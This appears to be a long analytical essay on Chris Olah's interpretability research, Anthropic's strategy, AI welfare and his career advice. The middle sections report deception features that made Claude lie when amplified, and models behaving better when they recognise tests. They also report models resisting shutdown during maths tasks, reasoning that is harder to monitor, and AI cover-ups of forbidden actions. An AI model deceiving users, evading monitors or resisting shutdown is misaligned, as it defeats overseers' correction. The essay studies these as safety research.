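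GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters, 3.5 million times as many as the 50,000 in the largest circuit anyone understood well. Olah's most encouraging number was a 50-fold reduction from symmetry. Curve detectors for different angles are rotated copies of one another and connect to their neighbours in the same way, so understanding one is enough to understand them all. If the same reduction applied throughout GPT-3, the gap would shrink to 70,000-fold. Even that is generous, because text has no obvious equivalent of a rotated curve. The reduction may also already be included in the 50,000 figure, which probably comes from the same curve circuits.

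Symmetry is one example of what Olah calls a motif, a pattern that recurs throughout a network. He borrowed the idea from Uri Alon and other systems biologists. Olah hoped that features would become crisper in better models, and he cited work by Jacob Hilton in which models trained on more varied data had more interpretable features. That result is about data variety, not model size.

Olah put most of his hope in approaches other than enlarging the existing method. He had noticed clusters of neurons that do similar things, and regions whose weights follow a regular pattern, rather like tissue in a body. A coarse map of a model might show where it does its social reasoning, and researchers could then study that part in detail, just as a doctor who suspects a heart problem can examine the heart without analysing the foot. Society could also employ more people. Olah thought that having 1,000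 people systematically audit networks would not be absurd if the stakes were high, and Wiblin asked why not 100,000.

Computers can now find the features using sparse autoencoders. Olah told the Lex Fridman Podcast that his colleague Tom Henighan had worked out how much data an autoencoder of a given size needs, which made the largest ones much easier to train. But somebody still has to decide what each feature means. In his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei estimates that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. At a minute per concept, Olah's 1,000 auditors would need about eight years to label them all, and the model would be out of date by then.

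Anthropic automates the labelling of features. In 2021 Olah had called automation a good fallback but not his favourite option. He wanted humans to do the understanding, and he worried that proposals for automation combined immature ideas about alignment with immature ideas about circuits, which gave them more ways to fail. By 2024 Claude was labelling his team's features, and he described the direction as exciting, although the labels were often true but too general. He was still a little suspicious, because an unsafe AI system might mislead the people who use it to check another, much as a compiler (the program that turns source code into a runnable program) can carry malware that it inserts into the next compiler. He did not think this was a big concern yet, and he admitted that he might be rationalising his wish for humans to understand everything.

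A listener had written to Wiblin with the worry that a superhuman system might have thoughts no human can think, a problem that more auditors would not solve. Olah answered with an argument from the designer Bret Victor. People cannot hear ultrasound, but they can see it by connecting a microphone to an oscilloscope, and interpretability tools might translate strange thoughts in the same way. Some models were better than Olah at telling dogs apart, and he had already learned things about the task from them. A later example from chess is more impressive. According to Wiblin's summary of a later interview, Lisa Schut and Been Kim taught grandmasters strategic concepts from the chess program AlphaZero that no human had discovered. Olah accepted that a system's thoughts might at some point become too alien to translate, but he thought that understanding systems somewhat above human level would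 still be a big win for safety.

### Deception inside Claude

In 2021 Olah warned researchers to watch for features that looked like social intelligence, because they would make deliberate manipulation easier. Three years later he described such features in Claude 3 Sonnet to Fridman. One is active when people lie or deceive, and when his team forced it on, Claude started lying to the user. Others concern withholding information, seeking power and coups, and forcing them on also made Claude behave in undesirable ways. Fridman wondered whether the method would catch only blatant cases. Olah said that a feature for insecure code fires most strongly on obvious examples, such as a command that switches off a security check, but it also fires on subtler flaws, such as buffer overflows, and on pictures of people clicking past a browser's security warning.

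Forcing a feature on shows that it can influence what Claude writes. To work as a lie detector, a feature would also have to be active whenever Claude itself was deceiving someone, and inactive when Claude was only reading a story about a liar. Olah said that this work was in its early days. The part of the network that researchers cannot see, which Olah calls dark matter, makes lies harder to detect. If all the known deception features are inactive, Claude may be honest, or it may be representing the deception in that unseen part. Olah told Fridman that he thinks a lot about what this means for safety, but he did not offer a solution.

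He also acknowledged the gap between such microscopic findings and the behaviour of a whole model. Biology has separate sciences for molecules, cells, tissues and organs, and Olah wants to find a neural network's equivalent of organs. He thinks researchers cannot go straight to these large structures, largely because superposition hides them until the small ones have been separated correctly. In 2021 he had suggested such structures as one way to close the scaling gap, and in 2024 he still hoped to find them.

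Researchers have since made some progress on narrow behaviours. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, tested Claude 3.5 Haiku on 129 two-choice questions, and it answered all of them correctly. When they added a sentence suggesting that the user would do harm with the answer, its score fell to 48.1 per cent, about chance. They traced the drop to attention, the mechanism by which a language model draws on earlier parts of the text. Features that detect harm interacted with a refusal feature to turn the model's attention away from the correct option. Turning down that refusal feature alone raised the score to 93 per cent.

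This is close to the problem that bothered Olah in 2021, where a model has the right answer but gives the wrong one. There is now a mechanism to explain it. But the behaviour is only a choice between A and B, and the researchers knew about it before they started. Anthropic also presents the work as preliminary, like something a colleague might share at a lab meeting.

### From full understanding to monitoring

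In his essay, Amodei says interpretability should aim for a "brain scan" with a high probability of revealing whether a model tends to deceive, seeks power or has other serious flaws. He would bet strongly on reaching that point within five to ten years, and Anthropic's goal was to detect most model problems reliably by 2027. But he thought AI systems equal to a "country of geniuses" might arrive in 2026 or 2027. If both forecasts are right, the full scan could come years after the systems for which it matters most.

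The essay also describes a practice audit in which one team at Anthropic deliberately trained a flaw into a model and several other teams tried to find it. More than one succeeded, and some of those made good use of interpretability tools. The exercise was useful, but unlike auditors of a real model, the teams knew there was a flaw to find.

Neel Nanda, who runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, grew more pessimistic about the larger ambition of interpretability in mid-2024, according to his profile at MATS, a research training programme. That was a few months before Olah spoke to Fridman. In July 2025, Nanda told Wiblin in an interview for 80,000 Hours that he no longer saw a way to understand models deeply and reliably. He said they were too complex and messy for anyone to prove that one was not deceptive. He did not expect any other method to provide such a proof,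 so he recommended a portfolio of imperfect safeguards. In effect, he gave up on the first of Olah's four outcomes but defended the third.

Nanda's main practical advice is to try simple methods first. Palisade Research had shown models resisting shutdown while they worked through maths problems, which looked like a drive for self-preservation. Nanda's colleague Senthooran Rajamanoharan read the models' chain of thought, the reasoning they write out before they answer, and found that they were resisting only in order to finish the problems. When he told them that allowing the shutdown was more important, they stopped resisting. For routine monitoring, Nanda favours linear probes, which had beaten sparse autoencoders in his team's tests. They are cheap enough to run on every request, whereas using another language model as the monitor might cost 100 times as much.

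In December 2025, Nanda and seven colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team had turned from reverse-engineering whole models to problems it could make measurable progress on. Their motivating example was Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Models sometimes recognise that they are being tested, so their good behaviour in tests may not carry over to ordinary use. Anthropic's researchers looked for directions in the model's activations that represented this recognition, suppressed them, and ran the tests again. Sonnet 4.5 then misbehaved somewhat more often. Olah had argued in 2021 that a model might do the right thing for the wrong reasons, and the audit provided some evidence of this in a commercial model. However, Nanda pointed out in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025) that simple steering had worked better than more complex methods.

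A year later, the interpretability team at Anthropic, Olah's company, described a similar turn in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). The team wrote that it used to focus mainly on a long-term plan to understand models fully, but now gives much more weight to work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that the chain of thought is becoming less useful. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Reading the chain of thought solved Nanda's shutdown puzzle, but it will solve fewer such puzzles if models do more of their reasoning without writing it out. This makes Olah's case for looking inside models stronger than it was in 2021.

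The other reason is that AI systems have misbehaved. Lindsey mentions cyberattacks by AI systems on real people and organisations, and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. The team now investigates what a model was "thinking" when it did such things, which gives society the kind of concrete evidence Olah had hoped for. But an investigation starts after a model has misbehaved, and a monitor mostly looks for kinds of misbehaviour that somebody has already described. Olah's original reason for looking inside models was to find problems that nobody had anticipated, and this remains the least developed part of the programme.

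### The case for training large models

Olah also had to justify Anthropic on safety grounds, since it had announced itself in 2021 as a safety company that would train large models. Wiblin asked whether this would speed up what they feared. Olah had a lot of sympathy for the objection, but thought that large models were coming whatever Anthropic did, and that they differed in kind from small ones. A small model can barely write coherently, so researchers can't use it to study why a model gives wrong answers to questions it can answer correctly. He estimated that safety researchers who have to wait for other people's models work one to three years behind. If the most important safety research is possible only on the most advanced systems, as many people feared, saving those years would matter a great deal.

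Olah also argued that if deep learning really is too dangerous to continue, the right response might be a moratorium on models above a certain size. He did not expect one without compelling evidence, which only people who work with large models could supply. He added that if AI is powerful enough to be so dangerous, a safe version could do an enormous amount to address global poverty, disease and factory farming, so never building it would also be a great failure. This second argument supports building such systems eventually, but it does not establish who should build them or how soon.

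Wiblin pressed Olah on how the benefits compared with the harm. Olah imagined one lab that spends 5 per cent of its effort on safety and another that spends 50 per cent, and supposed that access to large models made safety research 20 times as effective. Then the second lab gets 200 times as much safety from the same total effort. Most of that gain comes from the factor of 20, which was a guess. The evidence since then is mixed on whether safety research needs large models. Researchers first showed that sparse autoencoders work on a model with a single layer, which almost any university could have trained, but nobody could have discovered the silent reasoning of Mythos 5.2 in a small model.

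Olah worried less about AI progress itself than about races that tempt companies to cut corners. He thought a lab's conduct mattered more than its share of computing power. For example, a flashy demonstration could attract more investment than a dry technical report. He also believed his company would speed up progress only marginally, because so many others were already building large models. This was plausible, since the company had only 17 employees and no office at the time.

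The claim that Anthropic has only a marginal effect on the pace of AI is harder to maintain now. *Anthropic slows its next AI as calls to pace AI converge* (Linford, 2026) reports that in late 2026 Anthropic postponed the start of training for its next frontier model by six weeks, to January. Anthropic also asked Congress to consider an initial wait of 60 to 90 days before significantly more capable models help to improve their successors. OpenAI and Britain's prime minister followed with calls of their own. Olah's argument about evidence looks stronger as a result, since a company at the frontier is asking for a slowdown and others are joining in. But a six-week delay at one company would not make the news if that company's effect on the pace of AI were still marginal, and nobody can say how fast the field would have moved without it. The proposed wait is also short compared with the lead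 of one or two years that Amodei wrote in 2025 could decide whether interpretability's "brain scan" is ready in time.

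## Beauty, understanding and a research career

Olah has written that his research on neural networks has two goals, safety and beauty, and Lex Fridman asked him about beauty on the Lex Fridman Podcast. Olah thinks that networks build "enormous complexity and beauty" inside themselves, which few people look at because it is hard to understand. He said that neural networks disappoint some people, who see only simple rules that engineers scale up until they work, and no complex ideas. He compared this to calling evolution boring because it is only a few simple rules that run for a long time, even though it produced every living thing.

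He had made the same argument to 80,000 Hours in 2021, when a listener asked how much progress came from better algorithms and how much from more data and computing power. Researchers had already found scaling laws, which relate a model's average error L to its size N by a formula such as L = aN⁻ᵏ, where a and k are constants. On a plot with logarithmic axes this is a straight line. If k were 0.1, a model ten times larger would have an error about 21 per cent lower. Olah compared this to the physics of gases, where temperature and pressure describe a lot about a gas without reference to individual molecules. He also suggested that the abrupt jumps in particular skills might add up to this smooth curve. If so, a simple law for the whole model would be compatible with a great deal of structure inside it.

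The comparison with evolution shows that a simple process can produce something rich, but not that neural networks are rich, because simple processes also produce dull things. Tossing a coin a million times, for example, produces a long and complicated sequence with nothing in it to discover.

The dog-head circuit and the features that turn up in separately trained models are good evidence that neural networks have structure, though nobody knows how much of a large model is so orderly. Olah argues that researchers miss structure when they rely on summary statistics. His example is Anscombe's quartet, four sets of points that have the same mean and standard deviation but look very different on a plot. When people doubted that his team's pages of pictures were science, he answered that seeing cells through a microscope was also a qualitative result.

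Whether the structure is beautiful is a matter of taste. Olah described his own in 2021, when he was obsessed with the atmosphere. He loved that one idea, large loops of rising and sinking air, explains why the big deserts lie in two bands, why hurricanes hit Florida but not California, and why Jupiter has stripes. Neural networks do not yet have this kind of beauty, in which a simple idea predicts many facts. Researchers had to find high-low frequency detectors, as naturalists find species, rather than derive them from the rules of gradient descent. The pleasure Olah takes in networks is closer to a naturalist's.

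The claim that neural networks are worth studying for their own sake is a value judgement, so no experiment can settle it. Societies pay for astronomy and palaeontology on similar grounds. Evidence can only show whether the work keeps producing discoveries. In 2021 Olah thought that anyone who looked carefully inside a network would probably see something nobody had seen before. But to someone who thinks AI may be very dangerous, beauty would hardly justify assigning scarce researchers to this work. Olah avoids choosing between beauty and safety because he believes the same research serves both.

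### A safe future that nobody understands

In 2021 Olah told Wiblin that the future could be "kind of sad" even if AI is safe, with people living happy but irrelevant lives in a world they did not understand. Wiblin contrasted this with cars, since anyone curious can look up how a car works.

Olah's view depends on the premise that understanding has value beyond the comfort and safety it brings. Someone who thinks that only happiness matters would see nothing sad in his example. Most people already depend on drugs and aircraft they could not explain, but other people can explain them, and anyone willing to put in the effort can learn. In the future Olah fears, there would be nobody to ask. The value he places on understanding also made him reluctant to let AI systems do the work of interpretability.

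Olah finds the alternative, microscope AI, beautiful. An agent AI acts in the world and an oracle AI gives advice on what to do, but a microscope AI lets people see what it has learned so that they understand the world better themselves. In medicine, an agent would prescribe a drug, an oracle would tell the doctor which drug to prescribe, and a microscope would show the doctor what distinguishes the patients who respond to the drug. Olah thinks this is possible only if researchers really understand models, and he described it as an even stronger version of his best outcome for safety.

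Olah admitted that microscope AI is harder to achieve than the alternatives and "probably less competitive in some sense". A chess grandmaster who has learned new ideas from AlphaZero would still lose to AlphaZero, so anyone who only wants to win should let the program play. Similarly, a company whose staff must first understand what a model has learned will be slower than a rival that lets its model act directly. Microscope AI will therefore probably need people who value understanding enough to accept being less competitive.

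In 2021 Olah's only example of learning from a network was telling breeds of dog apart, an example he called silly. Schut and Kim's AlphaZero study, published in PNAS in 2025, is much closer to what he had in mind. High-low frequency detectors are another example, since finding them in a network led people to a fact about rodents. Olah told Fridman that neuroscientists might do well to work on artificial networks first, as an easier version of their own problem, and then return to the brain. Both examples are narrow, though, and people could check what they learned outside the network, at the chessboard or in a brain, which would be much harder to do with something a model had taught us about politics.

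### Could a network suffer?

Another listener asked in 2021 whether human-like neurons in networks should make people more worried that networks can suffer. Olah said he was not a philosopher and did not feel qualified to answer, but his instinct was that the concern was serious. He worried less about how likely such suffering was than about the fact that nobody would see it. Factory farms hide animals' suffering, he said, and a network on a server would show no outward sign of it. Someone could also multiply the number of suffering networks with a few clicks.

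These are reasons to think the harm would be very large if it existed, but they do not make it more likely. Suppose there is one chance in a thousand that a system suffers, and a company runs a million copies of it. The expected number of suffering systems is 1,000, but since the copies are identical, the actual number is probably either a million or zero. Olah wanted people to think carefully about such cases, and regretted that serious researchers avoided the subject for fear of looking like cranks.

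Olah called multimodal neurons "a little bit of a red flag", because scientists had previously seen them only in humans, and he wished that each such discovery would trigger a systematic review. They are very weak evidence of suffering. A neuron that recognises Spider-Man in a photograph and in writing is evidence about recognition, and Wiblin pointed out that an image classifier has no obvious counterpart to a desire.

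Olah doubted that reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it, separates networks that can suffer from those that can't, as many people thought. If a network trained to imitate an actor ended up behaving the same way as one trained by reinforcement, he would think it equally likely to suffer. This is in tension with his case for interpretability, which rests on the fact that two models can behave alike for different reasons. If the mechanism matters for honesty, it may matter for suffering too. He is right that the training method need not be decisive by itself, but one would still have to look inside both networks to see whether they work alike.

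Olah spoke at the Vatican on 25 May 2026, when Pope Leo XIV presented an encyclical on AI. In *Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah's remarks on Pope Leo XIV's encyclical "Magnifica humanitas"* (Olah, 2026), he says that AI models have turned out more "subtle, odd, and beautiful" than science fiction led people to expect. He also says that his team finds evidence of introspection, and finds internal states that "functionally mirror joy, satisfaction, fear, grief, and unease". He does not know what this means, but thinks it calls for continued discernment.

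These findings bear on suffering more directly than a Spider-Man neuron does, but a state can affect a model's behaviour as grief would without anyone feeling grief. Models learn from human writing, much of it about emotions, so one would expect them to represent emotions whether or not they have any. Olah compares a model to a fictional character brought to life, and readers don't think a character in a novel suffers.

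In private he seems to have pressed the issue harder. Catholic Culture's *Anthropic cofounder made case to Vatican that AI could be conscious* quotes a *New York Times* report that the Pope's firm position against AI consciousness alarmed Olah so much that he proposed withdrawing Anthropic from the event. At the Vatican, he and his team lobbied papal advisers to take the possibility seriously. Such lobbying doesn't require believing that models are conscious, but it goes well beyond the hesitant answer he gave in 2021.

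Anthropic had already taken one practical step in August 2025, when it let Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 end persistently abusive conversations. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, argues that AI systems are not conscious and do not suffer. The step protects nobody if he is right, though it has little downside. Even if he is wrong, it addresses only what users do in conversations, whereas Olah originally worried about harm that nobody would notice.

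### How Olah got into research

Olah told Wiblin and Harris in their career interview that he was in his first year at university when police wrongly accused a member of his community technology workshop in Toronto of making bombs. Olah took time off to support the man, whom the court later acquitted, and worked on 3D printers in the quiet months. In 2012 he received a Thiel Fellowship, which gave people under 20 $100,000 to pursue their own projects. He thinks the endorsement was worth more than the money, because the adults in his life had opposed his choices until an outside body backed him. He also told people he could still return to university after two years.

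Olah hoped that open-source design software would help bring 3D printers to everyone. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, told him over dinner that the project did not seem valuable but was a good way to develop skills. Olah was annoyed at first but later grateful. In hindsight he thinks progress on printers that could print themselves was largely an illusion, because the parts they could not print were the hard ones.

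About a year into the fellowship he switched to machine learning. Michael Nielsen, who was writing a textbook on neural networks, treated him much like a graduate student for six months or a year. Olah then wrote to research groups and gave talks. After he spoke at Google, Jeff Dean offered him an internship at Google Brain, which had about 30 people at the time. The internship lasted two years.

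At Google, Olah dropped his other projects to work on DeepDream, which Alex Mordvintsev had discovered. It was a forerunner of feature visualization, and its psychedelic images of dogs spread across the internet. The excitement lasted a month or two, and Olah regrets that his team did not yet understand what it had found. He compares DeepDream to noticing that a distorted piece of glass magnifies things, and feature visualization to a proper lens. He later moved to OpenAI to build a team around his own approach to interpretability and to share its research while it was still in progress.

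### Advice on skills, emails and problems

Olah divides research ability into taste and technique. Taste is the ability to choose good problems and ways to attack them. It is hard to acquire because it can take a whole project to find out whether an idea was good. He suggests listing possible problems and asking a mentor to rate each from one to ten. If you disagree with a rating, you can discuss it or run the experiment. For technique, he recommends pair programming, in which two people work on code together, because it passes on habits that nobody thinks to write down.

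He also strongly believes in emailing strangers. He estimates that 99 per cent of the emails he receives from them are terrible, so a good one can easily be the best of the week. He spent about a week on his email to the deep learning researcher Yoshua Bengio, who accepted him as a PhD student, though Olah did not go. His most successful emails were only a few paragraphs long, but he had read about five of the recipient's papers first. He advises people to write to researchers whose work interests them, and preferably not to the most famous.

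Olah's early contribution came from combining machine learning with drawing. He was not exceptional at either, but for a while he may have been the best in the world at the two together. If one person in 100 has each skill at a useful level, and the two are unrelated, only one in 10,000 has both. There are also many combinations to choose from, since 100 skills make 4,950 pairs. Most are useless, as Olah points out, so choosing one takes taste.

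Olah thinks of research as a market in which people invest in ideas. If you work on a problem that everyone considers important, you may bring the answer forward by a week or a month, which can be well worth doing. Or you can try to beat the market by finding something that others undervalue, because you have different goals or know something they don't. He bet that people could understand neural networks with enough effort. In 2021 he thought the bet had succeeded, but added that "the jury's still a little out".

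Most attempts to beat a market fail, and Olah stays motivated when success is rare by inventing units for small chances of important events. His "micromarriage", which he wrote about partly as a joke, is a one-in-a-million chance of meeting the person you will marry. It adapts the micromort, a one-in-a-million chance of death. Wiblin guessed that one social event might be worth between 1,000 and 10,000 micromarriages, though Olah objected that many people meet their partners in other ways. They agreed that the idea would also work for finding an outstanding job. If a careful email has a 2 per cent chance of leading to one, it is worth 20,000 "microjobs", and 50 such emails give about a 64 per cent chance of at least one success, if their results are independent. The unit lets you count an unanswered email as progress, but the count is only as accurate as your guess at the probability.

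### Research debt and Distill

Olah thinks science suffers from what he calls research debt, the extra effort newcomers need because earlier researchers left behind poor explanations, half-developed ideas and bad notation. It resembles technical debt in programming, where messy code written to finish quickly makes later work harder for everyone. He thinks much of the long effort needed to reach the frontier of a field is avoidable, though researchers often take pride in it.

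Olah argues that if everybody explains their work to everybody else, the effort of explaining grows in proportion to the number of researchers, but the effort of understanding grows roughly with its square. Suppose each of 200 researchers spends 10 hours explaining a result, and each colleague needs 2 hours to understand it. Together they spend 2,000 hours explaining and 79,600 understanding. If doubling the time spent on explanations halved the time needed to understand them, the total would fall from 81,600 hours to 43,800. In a group of five, the same change would raise the total from 90 hours to 120. Olah suspects that poor explanations limit how large a field can become before it splits into specialities.

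He also has a theory of why experts explain things badly. They already know the terms, so reading their own text doesn't strain their working memory, and they already know why the subject matters. When readers complain, experts add detail, which gives readers even more to keep in mind. Olah recommends diagrams, reminders in the margin and fewer new terms.

Universities gave little credit for tutorials and interactive articles, so Distill, the online journal Olah helped to found, was meant to publish them with peer review, in a form that hiring committees could recognise. By 2021 he thought much of this reasoning had been wrong. A good explanation might take five times as much work as an ordinary paper, so equal credit was not enough of an incentive, and people wrote them out of passion. Flexible institutions already rewarded unusual work wherever it appeared, and traditional ones found Distill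 too strange, so there were few institutions left for it to persuade. Some outsiders also thought it corrupt that the editors published in their own journal.

Olah still valued Distill for showing what articles could be and for trying experiments, such as publishing responses to a controversial paper in place of ordinary peer review. But in July 2021, a month before the interview came out, the editors announced a one-year break that they might extend indefinitely, and the journal did not return to regular publication. Anthropic's interpretability team continues its style in the interactive articles it publishes on its own website.

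### Would this work for somebody else?

Interviews with successful people suffer from survivorship bias, because people who left university, spent a week on an email and never got an answer aren't invited. 80,000 Hours' *Serendipity, weird bets, & cold emails that actually work* (2025) includes three excerpts from Olah's interview among advice from 16 guests. Another guest, Karnofsky, acknowledges the problem. He says it is hard to have well-founded empirical beliefs about career choice, and that his own come mostly from looking at people who do great things and asking how they got there.

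Some of Olah's advice is less exposed to this bias. His advice on emails draws on the many he receives, bad as well as good, and his advice on technique draws partly on mentoring other people. His advice to beat the market is much less reliable, because we rarely hear about bets that failed. Even so, Olah's own record is mixed. Interpretability became a field, but his bet on 3D printers failed and Distill fell short of its main aim.

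He also lists several advantages that a reader today may not have. He was very lucky in the people who helped him, and he entered a field that was small and growing fast. Almost all American work visas require a degree, so he needed a visa for people of extraordinary ability. His route would not be possible in law or medicine. Of the Thiel Fellows he saw thrive, some had finished a degree before they were 20, and many others had already completed large projects of their own. He suggests that people who can afford to try such a project use it to test whether they have the self-motivation to do without a university. He says that almost everyone who writes to ask him whether they should go to university should go.
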